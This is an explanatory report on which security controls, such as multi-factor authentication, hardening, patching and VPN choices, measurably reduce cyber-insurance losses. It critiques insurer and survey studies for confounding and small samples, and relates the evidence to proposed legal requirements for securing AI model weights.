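# Which security controls reduce losses, and what the evidence supports for required AI safeguards

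## Controls, losses and the question that AI rules raise

A security control is a technical or organisational measure to prevent, detect or limit a breach of computer systems. Passwords, software updates and backups are controls, and so are rules about who may administer a server. No organisation can afford all of them, so it matters which ones work. Insurers have a commercial reason to find out. They have sold cover against cyber incidents since the 1990s, and Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, put worldwide premiums at about $16 billion in 2025. Some governments now require security measures by law, so they also have a reason to find out which controls work before deciding which to require. A few of these laws apply to the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

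### One attack from entry to payout

On the evening of 2 August 2022 an intruder logged in to a system run by Advanced, a British software supplier to the National Health Service. The attack ended in ransomware, malicious software that scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, later timed the events almost to the second in its *Penalty Notice* (2025).

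The intruder logged in through Citrix, a program for reaching servers remotely, with a valid username and password. Nobody has established where those credentials came from. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Some attackers get around it with a fake login page that captures the code and reuses it immediately. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a hardware key, prevents this because a fake page cannot reuse its proof. Advanced had MFA on two products that together held about 95% of the personal data in its health division, but the intruder entered through a product without it and still reached the whole division's network.

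Five and a half hours later the intruder probably exploited Zerologon, a flaw in the Windows service that authenticates users across a network, and gained the rights of a domain administrator. Such an administrator can control all the accounts and machines in a network domain. Microsoft had issued a fix in August 2020. Installing such fixes is called patching, and patch cadence is how quickly an organisation does it. Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme, allowed 14 days to install critical fixes. Two years on, Advanced could not show whether the server had the fix. It owned software that scans for missing fixes but had not run those infrastructure scans in its health division.

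Hardening means enforcing safe settings on systems and removing services they do not need. It shrinks the attack surface, which is everything an outsider can reach and try to break into. At Advanced, tighter settings might have kept the intruder from breaking out of the Citrix session, and other settings might have stopped servers from connecting to the file-hosting sites that the intruder visited next.

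Privileged access management (PAM) limits who holds administrator rights, and when. It would have done little against Zerologon, which gives an attacker those rights without an administrator's account. It matters more where intruders start on an ordinary machine and then gain administrator rights, as they did in 2023 at Capita, a large British outsourcing company. The legal site Inside Privacy reports that the PAM measures missing at Capita included least privilege, under which each account has only the rights it needs, and just-in-time access, under which administrator rights last only as long as the task.

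Once the intruder at Advanced had administrator rights, they switched off antivirus software, explored the network and exfiltrated about 19 gigabytes of data, meaning they copied it out without permission. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on computers and servers that records activity, flags intrusions and can block them, but someone still has to act on its alerts. At Capita, an alert went up within ten minutes of the breach, but staff took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against a target of one hour, according to the regulator's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (ICO, 2025). The alert came from Capita's EDR software, and the security team usually had one analyst on each shift, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Managed detection and response (MDR) adds a staffed team to watch EDR or a similar tool, usually around the clock.

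The ransomware started running at Advanced at about 2 a.m. on 4 August, some 29 hours after the first login, and infected roughly 395 machines. The last control to come into play is backups, copies of data from which a victim can restore its systems without buying the attacker's key, so attackers try to destroy them. Advanced's customers waited between 18 and 284 days, depending on the product, while the company rebuilt. The response cost Advanced more than £21 million, and the ICO fined it a further £3.1 million.

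None of this was unusual. CISA and FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2024), an advisory on the Akira ransomware group, describes much the same sequence: remote access without MFA, stolen administrator credentials, removal of EDR, theft of data, then encryption. It advises organisations to keep backups offline and practise restoring from them.

If the victim has insurance, the bill then goes to the insurer. In one case from Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), an EDR tool largely stopped the encryption, but the attackers still took health records and Social Security numbers of more than four million people. Chubb reimbursed $4.7 million, over half of it for notifying the people affected. In February 2024, attackers disabled about 80% of the Canadian city of Hamilton's network but failed to destroy all its backups. The city refused to pay a ransom of roughly $18.5 million and spent $18.3 million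 on response and recovery. Its insurer paid nothing because the city had not finished installing MFA and the policy excluded losses whose root cause was missing MFA, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025).

The ICO concluded that MFA would probably have kept the intruder out of Advanced. That is a reasonable judgement about one company after the event, but it doesn't show how many other attacks MFA would stop, or whether the same money would do more good if spent on patching. Answering those questions requires comparing what happened to many organisations, some with the control and some without.

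### Frequency, severity and expected loss

Insurers count exposure in policy years, one policy year being one organisation insured for one year. Claim frequency is the number of claims per insured organisation per year. Claim severity is the average cost of a claim once one has occurred. Multiplied together they give the expected loss:

expected loss per policy year = claim frequency × claim severity

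The insurer Coalition had a claims rate of 1.54% and an average claim of $116,000 in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about $1,790 per policyholder. Claim frequency rose 3% from the previous year, but severity fell 19%, so the expected loss fell by about 17% (1.03 × 0.81 ≈ 0.83).

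In a hypothetical group of 4,000 firms, claim frequency is 2% a year and severity is $200,000. The firms file 80 claims a year, which cost $16 million, or $4,000 per firm. A control that halves frequency leaves 40 claims at $200,000 each, while one that halves severity leaves 80 claims at $100,000 each. Either control reduces the expected annual loss to $2,000 per firm. Adopting both reduces it to $1,000, provided that neither control interferes with the other.

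MFA mainly reduces the number of incidents, because it keeps some intruders out but does little to limit the cost of those who get in. Backups mainly reduce the cost of each incident. They don't affect how an attacker chooses to get in, but they can shorten a shutdown from months to days. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), from another cyber insurer, found that a third of ransomware claims in 2025 involved business interruption, and that those claims cost three times as much as the rest. Counting only claims would therefore tend to make backups look useless, while looking only at the cost per claim would miss most of the value of MFA.

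Severity can even rise when security improves. Financial fraud, in which criminals trick a firm into sending them money, made up 30% of At-Bay's claims in 2025 and cost $123,000 on average, compared with $221,000 for all claims. If a control had stopped all of those frauds and nothing else, the average cost of the remaining claims would have been about $263,000, nearly a fifth higher, even though the total loss would have fallen by a sixth.

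Insurers' figures also leave out part of the harm. The largest business-interruption claim in At-Bay's data was $5 million because that was the limit of the victim's cover, and At-Bay thinks the true cost was probably much higher. Hamilton's taxpayers paid the $18.3 million there.

### Comparing firms with and without a control

Suppose that another 4,000 firms have some control in place and that the first 4,000 do not. A year later the claims look like this:

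| | Firms with a claim | Firms without a claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control in place | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |
| No control | 80 | 3,920 | 4,000 |

The risk of a claim is 1% in the top row of the table and 2% in the bottom row. Relative risk is the first divided by the second, here 0.5, and the percentage reduction is one minus the relative risk, here 50%. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, uses the inverse of relative risk, which it calls signal strength. This is the incident rate without the control divided by the rate with it, here 2. A signal strength of 1.25 means a 20% reduction, and a signal strength of 4 means a 75% reduction.

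None of these ratios shows how common incidents were to begin with. The 50% reduction in the table is a drop of one percentage point, so 100 firms would have to adopt the control to avoid one claim a year.

Many studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares claims to non-claims in each row. Here it is 40/3,960 divided by 80/3,920, or 0.495. The odds ratio is close to the relative risk only when events are rare. If 40% of protected firms and 80% of unprotected firms suffered an attack, the relative risk would still be 0.5 but the odds ratio would be 0.17, and a reader who mistook it for a relative risk would greatly overestimate the control's effect.

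The more serious problem is confounding, where a third factor leads to both the control and the better outcome. The numbers in the table could arise even if the control did nothing. Well-run firms might have a claim rate of 0.5% and badly run firms a rate of 2.5%. If well-run firms were also more likely to buy security products, they might make up 3,000 of the 4,000 firms with the control and only 1,000 of the 4,000 without it. Firms with the control would then file 40 claims (15 from well-run firms and 25 from badly run ones), while firms without it would file 80 (5 and 75), so the control would appear to halve the risk.

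An analyst who knew which firms were well run could compare similarly run firms and see the effect disappear, but usually nobody has measured how well firms are run. Confounding can also hide a real benefit. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, point out that financial firms invest in the best controls and still suffer many incidents because attackers target them in particular.

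### What a rule-maker would want to know

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it has learned in training, often hundreds of billions or more. They are the product of the developer's spending on data, computing and research, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable machines. A thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what happens to the copy.

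The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. A company can change a stolen password, but stolen weights keep working whatever happens to the original. Ordinary data theft poses the same problem, because backups cannot undo it. In Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report*, ransomware attacks that combined theft with encryption cost twice as much as those that used encryption alone. The size of the weights offers limited protection. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, and Capita's attackers removed nearly that much data in two days.

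Lawmakers in the European Union and California now ask developers of the most capable AI models to secure them. This raises the question of whether measured evidence shows which protections to require. Woods and Seymour start from the modest principle that, other things being equal, more effective measures should come before less effective ones. Applying this principle requires a ranking of measures by effectiveness, but there is little data to support one. *Counting the costs*, a study of cybersecurity statistics by the Atlantic Council think tank, argues that American policymakers cannot compare measures by the harm they prevent. The White House's cyber office had told auditors that outcome measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general".

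Evidence on security controls comes from several sources. Insurers compare applicants' answers to security questionnaires with the claims they later file, which covers controls deep inside a network but depends on truthful answers. Scanning companies probe firms' internet-facing machines and compare the results with claims, which reliably measures what an attacker can see from outside but misses internal controls. Claim files record what intruders did after they got in and what it cost, but only for firms that had a loss. Platform companies such as Microsoft and Google hold login records for vast numbers of accounts and can compare those that use multi-factor authentication with those that do not. In experiments, researchers decide who gets a control, ideally at random, which deals with confounding directly. Evaluations of mandates compare security or losses before and after a government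 or an insurer made a control compulsory. Specialists can also build threat models without loss data, by describing the likely attackers and reasoning about what would stop each of them. RAND, an American research institute, used this method to develop its security levels for model weights.

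## Security questionnaires matched with insurance claims

Insurers can seldom inspect a client's network from the inside, so they ask questions about its security before selling cover. Marsh McLennan collects organisations' answers to hundreds of such questions in its Cyber Self-Assessment and also holds records of American cyber claims going back to 2010. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matches the answers with the claims and ranks controls by how much less often the firms that had them suffered an incident. Hardening ranked first by a wide margin, while multi-factor authentication (MFA), which most insurers require, was not in the top ten.

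### How the study worked

The analysts began with twelve kinds of control that insurers had come to require and kept the nine they expected to have a large effect on how often incidents happen. They dropped backups, incident response planning and checks on suppliers, so the ranking contains no evidence for or against backups.

They then turned every answer into a yes or a no. Where a question offered ranges, they set a cut-off. For one question about managing devices, only "75% to 100%" counted as a yes, so a firm that covered 70% of its devices was grouped with a firm that covered none.

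Next they matched the answers with incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. An incident could be a paid claim or a "notice of circumstance", in which a firm tells its insurer about an event that has not caused an insured loss. Stransky (2024), in *Quantifying the Cost of Cyber Risk*, a presentation by the head of Marsh McLennan's analytics centre, adds that the study used only claims that stemmed from malicious attacks. For each question, the analysts divided the incident rate without the control by the rate with it:

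signal strength = P(incident | no control) / P(incident | control)

These were the ten highest results, with the share of firms that had each control:

| Control | Signal strength | Firms with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce and reapply configuration settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Management of local administrator rights on each computer | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security, an early form of EDR | 2.23 | 82% |
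| Monitoring centre with alert thresholds and checks for unauthorised access | 2.19 | 88% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Simulated phishing of staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Network intrusion detection or prevention | 1.67 | 88% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Testing email attachments in isolation before delivery | 1.56 | 75% |
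| Monitoring centre that also has round-the-clock staffing, threat intelligence and incident response | 1.56 | 85% |

The analysts assessed each control separately, without adjusting for the firm's other controls. Firms that enforce settings centrally also tend to have endpoint security, so each control's ratio includes some of the effect of the others. Marsh McLennan therefore warns against adding or multiplying the ratios.

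The ratios are also open to confounding, and *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* criticises the study for this. Marsh McLennan did not adjust for size or industry, although 18.8% of educational organisations had an incident during the year, compared with 7.0% of manufacturers. Only 63% of the educational organisations had advanced endpoint security, and Marsh McLennan attributes education's high incident rate to missing controls. But attackers may favour universities for other reasons, or open campus networks may be harder to defend. In either case, some of the 2.23 ratio for endpoint security would reflect differences between industries rather than the effect of the control.

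The same analytics centre made fairer comparisons in Marsh's *MythBusters* (2026), a study with the University of St. Gallen of whether buying cyber insurance attracts ransomware. *MythBusters* adjusted for year, revenue, number of employees, industry and location, compared firms whose risk had followed similar trends before the purchase, and published 95% confidence intervals. The study of controls did none of these things. *MythBusters* found no evidence that insurance raised the risk.

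### How much weight the hardening result can bear

Marsh McLennan said in its press release that firms with automated hardening were "nearly six times less likely" to have a cyber incident. Since 96% of firms had this control, the comparison depends on the 4% that did not.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the few firms without the control had an incident. Across all industries, 9.6% of firms had one. If that average covers the same firms as the 5.58 figure, then about 8% of firms with the control had an incident, compared with about 45% of firms without it. That 45% is more than twice the rate in education, the highest of the industries listed.

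An invented example shows how uncertain a ratio from such a small group can be. Suppose that 80 firms in a sample of 2,000 lack a control and 9 of them have a claim, while 39 of the 1,920 firms with the control have one. The claim rates are 11.25% and 2.03%, which gives a ratio of about 5.5. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(1/9 − 1/80 + 1/39 − 1/1,920) ≈ 0.35

and the 95% interval, a range calculated so that it captures the true ratio in 95% of such samples, runs from roughly 2.8 to 11. Most of the uncertainty comes from the nine claims. If three of those nine firms had been luckier, the ratio would have been 3.7.

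Incidents were four times as common in Marsh McLennan's data as in this example, so the interval would be narrower. If the same 48 claims came from 500 firms, 20 without the control and 480 with it, the overall rate would be 9.6% and the interval would run from about 3.1 to 9.8. In a sample of 2,000 firms with that rate, it would run from about 4.2 to 7.4. Marsh McLennan published neither intervals nor the number of firms. Stransky gives a sample size of almost 18,000 organisations for a similar comparison using dark web data, but none for the questionnaire study. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole hardening result, but it could explain much of hardening's lead over the second-ranked control. The top ten also came from a much longer list of questions. Chance is likely to have inflated the highest of many ratios, especially if it is based on a small group.

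The answers to the hardening question are also hard to interpret. It was about tools "such as, active directory group policy", a standard feature of Windows networks that lets administrators push settings to every machine. A firm that answered "no" probably does not manage its computers centrally at all, and is likely to lack much more than hardening. A "yes" does not show which settings a firm enforces or whether they are safe, so a regulator who wanted to act on the 5.58 figure would not know what to tell firms to do.

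Even if every ratio measured a true effect, requiring hardening would reduce incidents less than requiring some other controls, because nearly every firm already has it. Extending hardening to the remaining 4% of firms would lower the overall incident rate from 9.6% to about 8.1%. Extending management of local administrator rights to all firms would lower it to about 4.3%, and doing the same with the seven-day target for high-severity flaws would lower it to about 5.0%. A mandate's potential effect depends on how many firms would have to change as well as on signal strength.

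### Odd results for patching and MFA

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical". Fixing critical flaws quickly has a signal strength of 1.57, compared with 2.19 for high-severity flaws, even though it should matter at least as much.

The most likely explanation is a difference in which firms answered yes to each question. A firm that aims to fix high-severity flaws within a week almost certainly aims to fix critical ones as fast, so the 24% of firms with the stricter target are probably a subset of the 53% with the looser one. On that assumption, the published figures imply incident rates of about 5% for firms that aim to fix both kinds of flaw within a week, 10% for firms that aim to fix only critical flaws that fast, and 12% for firms with neither target. The lower rate among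 firms with the stricter target may come from patching more flaws quickly, or it may be that only unusually well-run firms set such a demanding target. Both questions concerned a firm's target, not how quickly it installed fixes in practice.

Requiring MFA for all remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25, but requiring it for all administrator access scored 0.85, and requiring it for the most critical data or systems scored 0.84. A ratio of 0.85 means that firms with the control had about 18% *more* incidents than firms without it. Marsh McLennan interprets these low ratios as no discernible effect, which is sensible, since few people believe that MFA for administrators makes attacks more likely. But it interprets ratios above one as the effect of the control. If confounding or chance produced the low ratios, they could just as easily make a useless control look 18% helpful.

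Firms that answered yes to all three MFA questions did better, with a signal strength of 1.44, or about 31% fewer incidents. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA works only when a firm applies it broadly, but the wording of the questions casts some doubt on this. The question about critical data begins "In addition to the capabilities listed above", so a firm that read it literally could say yes only if it had all three. The firms that said yes to that question would then be the same firms that had all three. In that case, the ratio could rise from 0.84 for that question to 1.44 for all three only because the analysts compared these firms with a different group, presumably firms that had none of the three. Firms with partial MFA would then have had fewer incidents than firms with complete MFA, which is the opposite of what Marsh McLennan concludes. Firms may not have read the question so closely,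 but then it is unclear what their answers mean.

MFA is very good at protecting individual accounts, so its weak result here needs explaining. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests that firms may roll it out unevenly, or that Marsh McLennan's clients may be large organisations whose attackers have the resources to bypass it. It adds that the result may be spurious, because the analysts tested one control at a time.

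Some firms may not have had the MFA they reported. In March 2022 the president of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, signed a statement about the company's MFA when it applied to the insurer Travelers for cover. Ransomware hit the company in May. Travelers then alleged that MFA protected only the company's firewall and not its servers, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that by August the two sides had agreed to ask a court to void the policy from its start. Honest respondents can also struggle to answer some questions. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives the example of annual spending on IT security, which many firms cannot separate from the rest of their budget. If victims and other firms misreport equally often, such errors pull ratios towards one, so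 they could help explain the weak result for MFA but not the strong one for hardening.

### The 2025 update

Marsh McLennan repeated the comparison in *Cybersecurity signals*, matching questionnaire answers from thousands of organisations with claims. By then most firms had most of the controls, so the analysts paid more attention to how thoroughly firms used them. The press release on the company's website, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), ranks hardening first, followed by EDR, monitoring, staff training and incident response planning. The version that Marsh McLennan first released through Business Wire omitted hardening and ranked response planning fourth. Neither version explains the difference.

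The release gives percentages for three findings. Each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of workstations and laptops with EDR was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a firm with full coverage would be about 34% less likely to have a breach than a firm with none (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other MFA. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a "material cyber event" than firms that did not.

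According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), firms that let EDR block suspicious activity also did better, as did firms that automated their patching. Realistic, up-to-date phishing simulations mattered more than the number of training sessions. Setting patching priorities by CVSS score alone was a weaker signal. These findings are more useful to a rule-maker than knowing whether a firm owns a product, because they suggest what a requirement would have to specify.

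But these effects are much smaller than those of 2023. Effects of 9% and 13% correspond to signal strengths of only 1.10 and 1.15, which are closer to one than the 0.85 that Marsh McLennan had earlier dismissed. Modest confounding could account for them. With the earlier claim rates of 0.5% for well-run firms and 2.5% for badly run ones, exercises could do nothing and still appear to reduce claims by 13%. This would happen if 60% of the firms that hold exercises were well run, compared with 50% of the rest, because their claim rates would then be 1.3% and 1.5%.

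Chance could also produce a difference like this, unless the sample was large. In another invented case, 200 of 2,000 firms without exercises have an incident, compared with 174 of 2,000 firms with exercises. That is a 13% reduction, but the 95% interval runs from a 28% reduction to a 6% increase.

### Why rehearsing for a breach might predict fewer breaches

In a tabletop exercise, managers and technical staff talk through an imaginary attack and decide what each of them would do. This prepares a firm to respond after a break-in. The 2023 study had left out response planning because it was not expected to affect frequency much, so its appearance among the top five two years later was a surprise.

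Marsh McLennan's explanation is that exercises have side benefits. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) describes teams that identify gaps during an exercise and close them before an attack. This is plausible, since a team rehearsing a ransomware attack may discover, for instance, that an old remote login lacks MFA.

Another possibility is that exercises are a sign of good management and do little by themselves to keep intruders out. Comparing firms with the same other controls would not show whether exercises prompt firms to add controls or well-run firms merely tend to have both, because the apparent effect of exercises should shrink in either case. Analysts could learn more from dates, by checking whether firms added controls after they began to hold exercises and whether their incidents fell only after that.

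The way incidents are counted may also contribute, because Marsh McLennan sees claims and notices, not break-ins. If a practised team isolated an infected laptop within an hour, the firm would have little reason to call its insurer. Exercises could therefore lower the number of recorded incidents without preventing any intrusions. The same could be true of backups, which casts some doubt on leaving them out of a study of incident frequency.

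### A national survey with the opposite raw result

Marsh McLennan does not report whether firms filled in the questionnaire before or after their incidents. The order matters because victims often buy security products after an attack. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues compared firms with publicly disclosed ransomware attacks to similar firms without them, and found that the victims' security tools covered a broader range of functions after the attacks (*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*).

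Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to solve this problem with a survey of Israeli businesses. The country's statistics bureau and cyber directorate sent it to 2,500 firms in 2020 and 2021. Answering was compulsory, and 81% did. The researchers analysed the 993 firms that knew of a set of security directives the cyber directorate issued in 2017. They focused especially on six basic controls: a strong password policy, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. Of the 993 firms, 37% had all six.

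The counts in Gandal and colleagues' 2022 working paper imply that about 56% of firms with all six controls had dealt with an attack in the previous year, compared with 40% of the other firms. Marsh McLennan's method would give the six controls a signal strength of about 0.7. Gandal and colleagues say the controls look harmful in the raw numbers because firms add controls after an attack and because attractive targets protect themselves more.

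To get around this, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many controls firms have and affects incidents only through those controls. Their instrument was whether a firm had fully implemented the 2017 directives, since a firm that had done so probably installed its controls before the year in question. Of the firms that had fully implemented them, 45% had all six controls and 42% reported an incident. Of the rest, 31% had all six and 49% reported an incident. If the 14-point difference in controls caused the entire 7-point difference in incidents, having all six must lower a firm's risk of an incident by about 50 percentage points. After adjusting for size, industry and internet use, they estimated a reduction of 38 points.

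This is the source of their best-known result, that the six controls reduce the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. Those percentages are the model's estimates for the riskiest firms, large ones with high revenue, online sales and cloud services, not rates observed in two groups. The 38-point reduction has a standard error of 22 points, so the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The model also subtracts the same 38 points from every firm's risk. For a firm with none of the risk factors, it gives a probability of 26% without the six controls and an impossible minus 12% with them, so the estimate cannot apply to every firm.

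More depends on whether implementing the directives affects incidents only through the controls in the survey. Gandal and colleagues treat implementation as a sign of vigilance and argue that vigilance works through those controls. But vigilant firms may also read their alerts, remove old accounts and question odd invoices, which a count of six controls doesn't measure. If so, the estimated benefit of the controls includes benefits that come from the people running them, which is the confounding that the method was meant to remove. The researchers note a possible error in the other direction, since some firms may have implemented the directives because of an attack, which would make the controls look less effective than they are. The survey doesn't show which error is larger.

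The survey also relied on firms' own reports for both the controls and the attacks. Its definition of an incident included attempts that a security team had to handle, so a firm with good monitoring might report more incidents simply because it noticed more. The researchers drew no conclusions about particular controls. They could not study losses either, because only about a tenth of the firms that reported an incident said it had harmed them.

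## Internet scans matched with claims: exposed devices, patching and email

Insurers and security-rating companies scan firms from the internet because firms can misreport their security on a questionnaire but have less control over how their machines respond to outside connections. A scanner tries each of a firm's internet addresses, notes which ports (numbered channels for different services) accept a connection, and records what the software sends back, often its name and version. An analyst can then group firms by a feature, such as their make of firewall, and compare how often each group later files a claim.

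One advantage of this design is that scans are dated, so a breach cannot affect a score recorded before it. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* matched scores from the rating company Bitsight at the start of each year with later incidents. The data covered 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years, 2.35% of which included an incident, or about 375 incidents in all. By contrast, the raw figures in the Israeli survey mixed controls that firms had before an attack with controls they added after it.

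Scans miss internal controls, such as who holds administrator rights, whether anyone watches the alerts and whether the backups work. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour say that scans give good data on part of a network, while questionnaires give poor data on all of it. They also warn of a searchlight effect, in which researchers study whatever is easy to measure. The many findings about exposed devices therefore don't mean that internal controls matter less.

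### Remote access: shares of claims and rates per owner

A virtual private network (VPN) gives staff an encrypted connection to their firm's network from outside. If a firm runs its own VPN, the device that accepts those connections, often a firewall, has to be reachable from the internet, so attackers can reach it too. Remote desktop, a Windows feature for operating a computer from a distance, carries the same risk when a firm leaves it open to the internet.

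Among At-Bay's ransomware claims with a known entry point, attackers got in through a VPN in 38% of cases in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. All remote access tools together accounted for 63% in 2023 and 80% in 2024, according to At-Bay's *2025 InsurSec Report* (2025). In 2025, VPNs and remote desktop accounted for 87%, and no ransomware claims began with an email.

SonicWall, an American firewall maker, made the device in 55% of the 2025 cases that began with remote access. That would be about 48% of all ransomware claims (0.55 × 0.87), but At-Bay also gives SonicWall's share as one in three, and the press release behind FF News' *1 in 3 Ransomware Claims Started with SonicWall in 2025* (2026) adds "27%" in brackets. The figures may have different denominators, such as all claims for one and only claims with an identified device for another.

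All of these figures are shares of claims, and a product's share depends on how many firms own it. Suppose that an insurer has 10,000 clients:

| | Firms | Ransomware claims | Share of claims | Claims per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN A | 6,000 | 60 | 60% | 1.0 |
| VPN B | 1,000 | 30 | 30% | 3.0 |
| No VPN | 3,000 | 10 | 10% | 0.3 |

VPN A appears in most of the claims, but 60% of the clients own it, so its owners face no more than the average risk. Owners of VPN B file half as many claims in total as owners of VPN A, but each is three times as likely to file one. If the products caused the difference, a firm that switched from A to B because B appeared in fewer claims would triple its risk.

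Some exposed features are so common that they would appear in most claims even if they didn't raise the risk of a loss. For example, more than 65% of the businesses that applied to Coalition for insurance had a login panel exposed to the web, according to Claims Journal (2025).

The VPN share rose from 38% to 73% both because ransomware through VPNs became more frequent and because ransomware by other routes became less frequent, provided that the claims with a known entry point are typical. At-Bay publishes an index of how often its clients file ransomware claims, with 2021 set at 100. The index stood at 83 in 2023, 97 in 2024 and 99 in 2025. Multiplying it by each year's VPN share gives about 32, 64 and 72, so ransomware claims through VPNs more than doubled per client. Claims through all other routes fell from about 51 to 27. Some of the VPN increase may come from more clients having a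 VPN, but attackers also seem to have changed their methods.

The absence of email from At-Bay's ransomware claims is harder to generalise. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 organisations in 17 countries that had suffered ransomware attacks, and they traced half of the incidents to malicious email or phishing. At-Bay, by contrast, insures mostly small and medium-sized American businesses. The two companies may also classify the same attack differently. If an attacker steals a password through a phishing email and uses it to log in to a VPN, the victim may report the email as the cause while the insurer records the VPN.

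### Claim rates for owners of particular devices

At-Bay also published rates per owner in its October 2025 product rankings. At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* reports that firms with a Cisco or Citrix VPN were 6.8 times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as firms with no VPN that At-Bay could detect. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools...* gives ratios of 5.8 for SonicWall, 5.5 for Palo Alto Networks and 5.3 for Fortinet. At-Bay's announcement, *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025), reports that firms running any VPN on their own premises had nearly four times the risk of firms with a cloud-based VPN or none. At-Bay recommends that VPN owners move to cloud-based access or buy managed detection and response, which it sells.

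These ratios depend heavily on the comparison group. A firm with no detectable VPN may be a ten-person business that keeps everything in the cloud, while a firm with its own VPN has an internal network worth breaking into. Larger firms also file claims far more often. Risk & Insurance reported that Coalition's claim frequency in 2025 was 5.72% for businesses with revenue above $100 million and 1.21% for those below $25 million. At-Bay told journalists that it had adjusted for how common each product was, but that only converts shares of claims into claim rates and doesn't account for firm size.

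But firm size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In 2024, At-Bay's clients in the largest of three revenue bands had about 5.5 times as many ransomware claims per firm as those in the smallest. Even if every Cisco and Citrix owner were in the top band and every firm without a VPN were in the bottom one, revenue band alone would produce a ratio of 5.5, not 6.8. A less extreme split would produce a much lower ratio. For example, the ratio would be about 2.5 if 50% of owners were in the bottom band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the top, compared with 95%, 4% and 1% of firms without a VPN. The rest of the gap could come from the device itself or from other differences between the firms, such as industry or the age of their equipment.

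Changes in claim rates over time are harder to attribute to the kind of firm that buys a product. Businesses that exposed a Cisco Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA), a combined firewall and VPN, to the internet had about 2.5 times the usual claim rate in 2021 and 2022 and nearly 5 times in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Coalition* (2024). The figure for Fortinet devices stayed at about two. Insurance Journal reported that Coalition attributed the Cisco increase to several critical ASA flaws that came to light in 2023 and to the Akira ransomware group's exploitation of an older flaw from 2020. Cisco's customers are unlikely to have become twice as careless within a year while Fortinet's stayed the same, so the flaws are the better explanation for the increase. The earlier Cisco figure and the steady Fortinet figure could still reflect the kind of firm that buys these devices.

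The estimates also vary between publications. Coalition put the Fortinet multiple at three in its 2023 claims report and at two in *The State of Active Insurance* (2024). For 2025 it gave only ranges, reported in Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). Firms with an exposed VPN login panel had three to four times the risk, and firms with exposed remote desktop had three to eight times the risk.

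Insurers' own decisions may explain some of this instability. Seymour and Woods (2024), in *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, a presentation to American insurance regulators, cite an At-Bay figure of 11 for firms with self-managed Cisco or Citrix VPNs, compared with 6.8 the following year. They point out that once an insurer identifies a risky product, it avoids firms that use it or makes them take precautions. The users who remain in its data are then safer than users elsewhere, so the product looks less dangerous than it is.

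### Patching and software past its support date

Scans can also show which known flaws a firm has left open on its internet-facing machines. Marsh McLennan's questionnaire covered only patching targets, and practice can fall far short of them. Tyra reports in *Ranking Email Security Solutions*, written for At-Bay, that clients took an average of about ten weeks to fix a high-severity flaw after At-Bay told them about it, and that this was twice as fast as other organisations.

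Several data sets link slow patching with claims. Bitsight's patching score reflects how many of a firm's systems have important unfixed flaws. Marsh McLennan found that 14 of Bitsight's measures correlate with incidents. Bitsight reports that the patching score ranked first among them, though *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* places it second, behind Bitsight's overall rating. Marsh McLennan also worked on SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, in which patching came second of seven factors. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard both sell the scores that these studies support. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, found that patching was the best technical predictor of claims, but that a firm's revenue predicted them better.

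These correlations can be confounded in the same way as the questionnaire results, so the best predictor of claims may not be the best way to prevent them. Seymour and Woods note that an insurer can set prices using correlation alone but needs to understand causes before it offers discounts for a control. A regulator needs to understand those causes at least as well before making the control compulsory.

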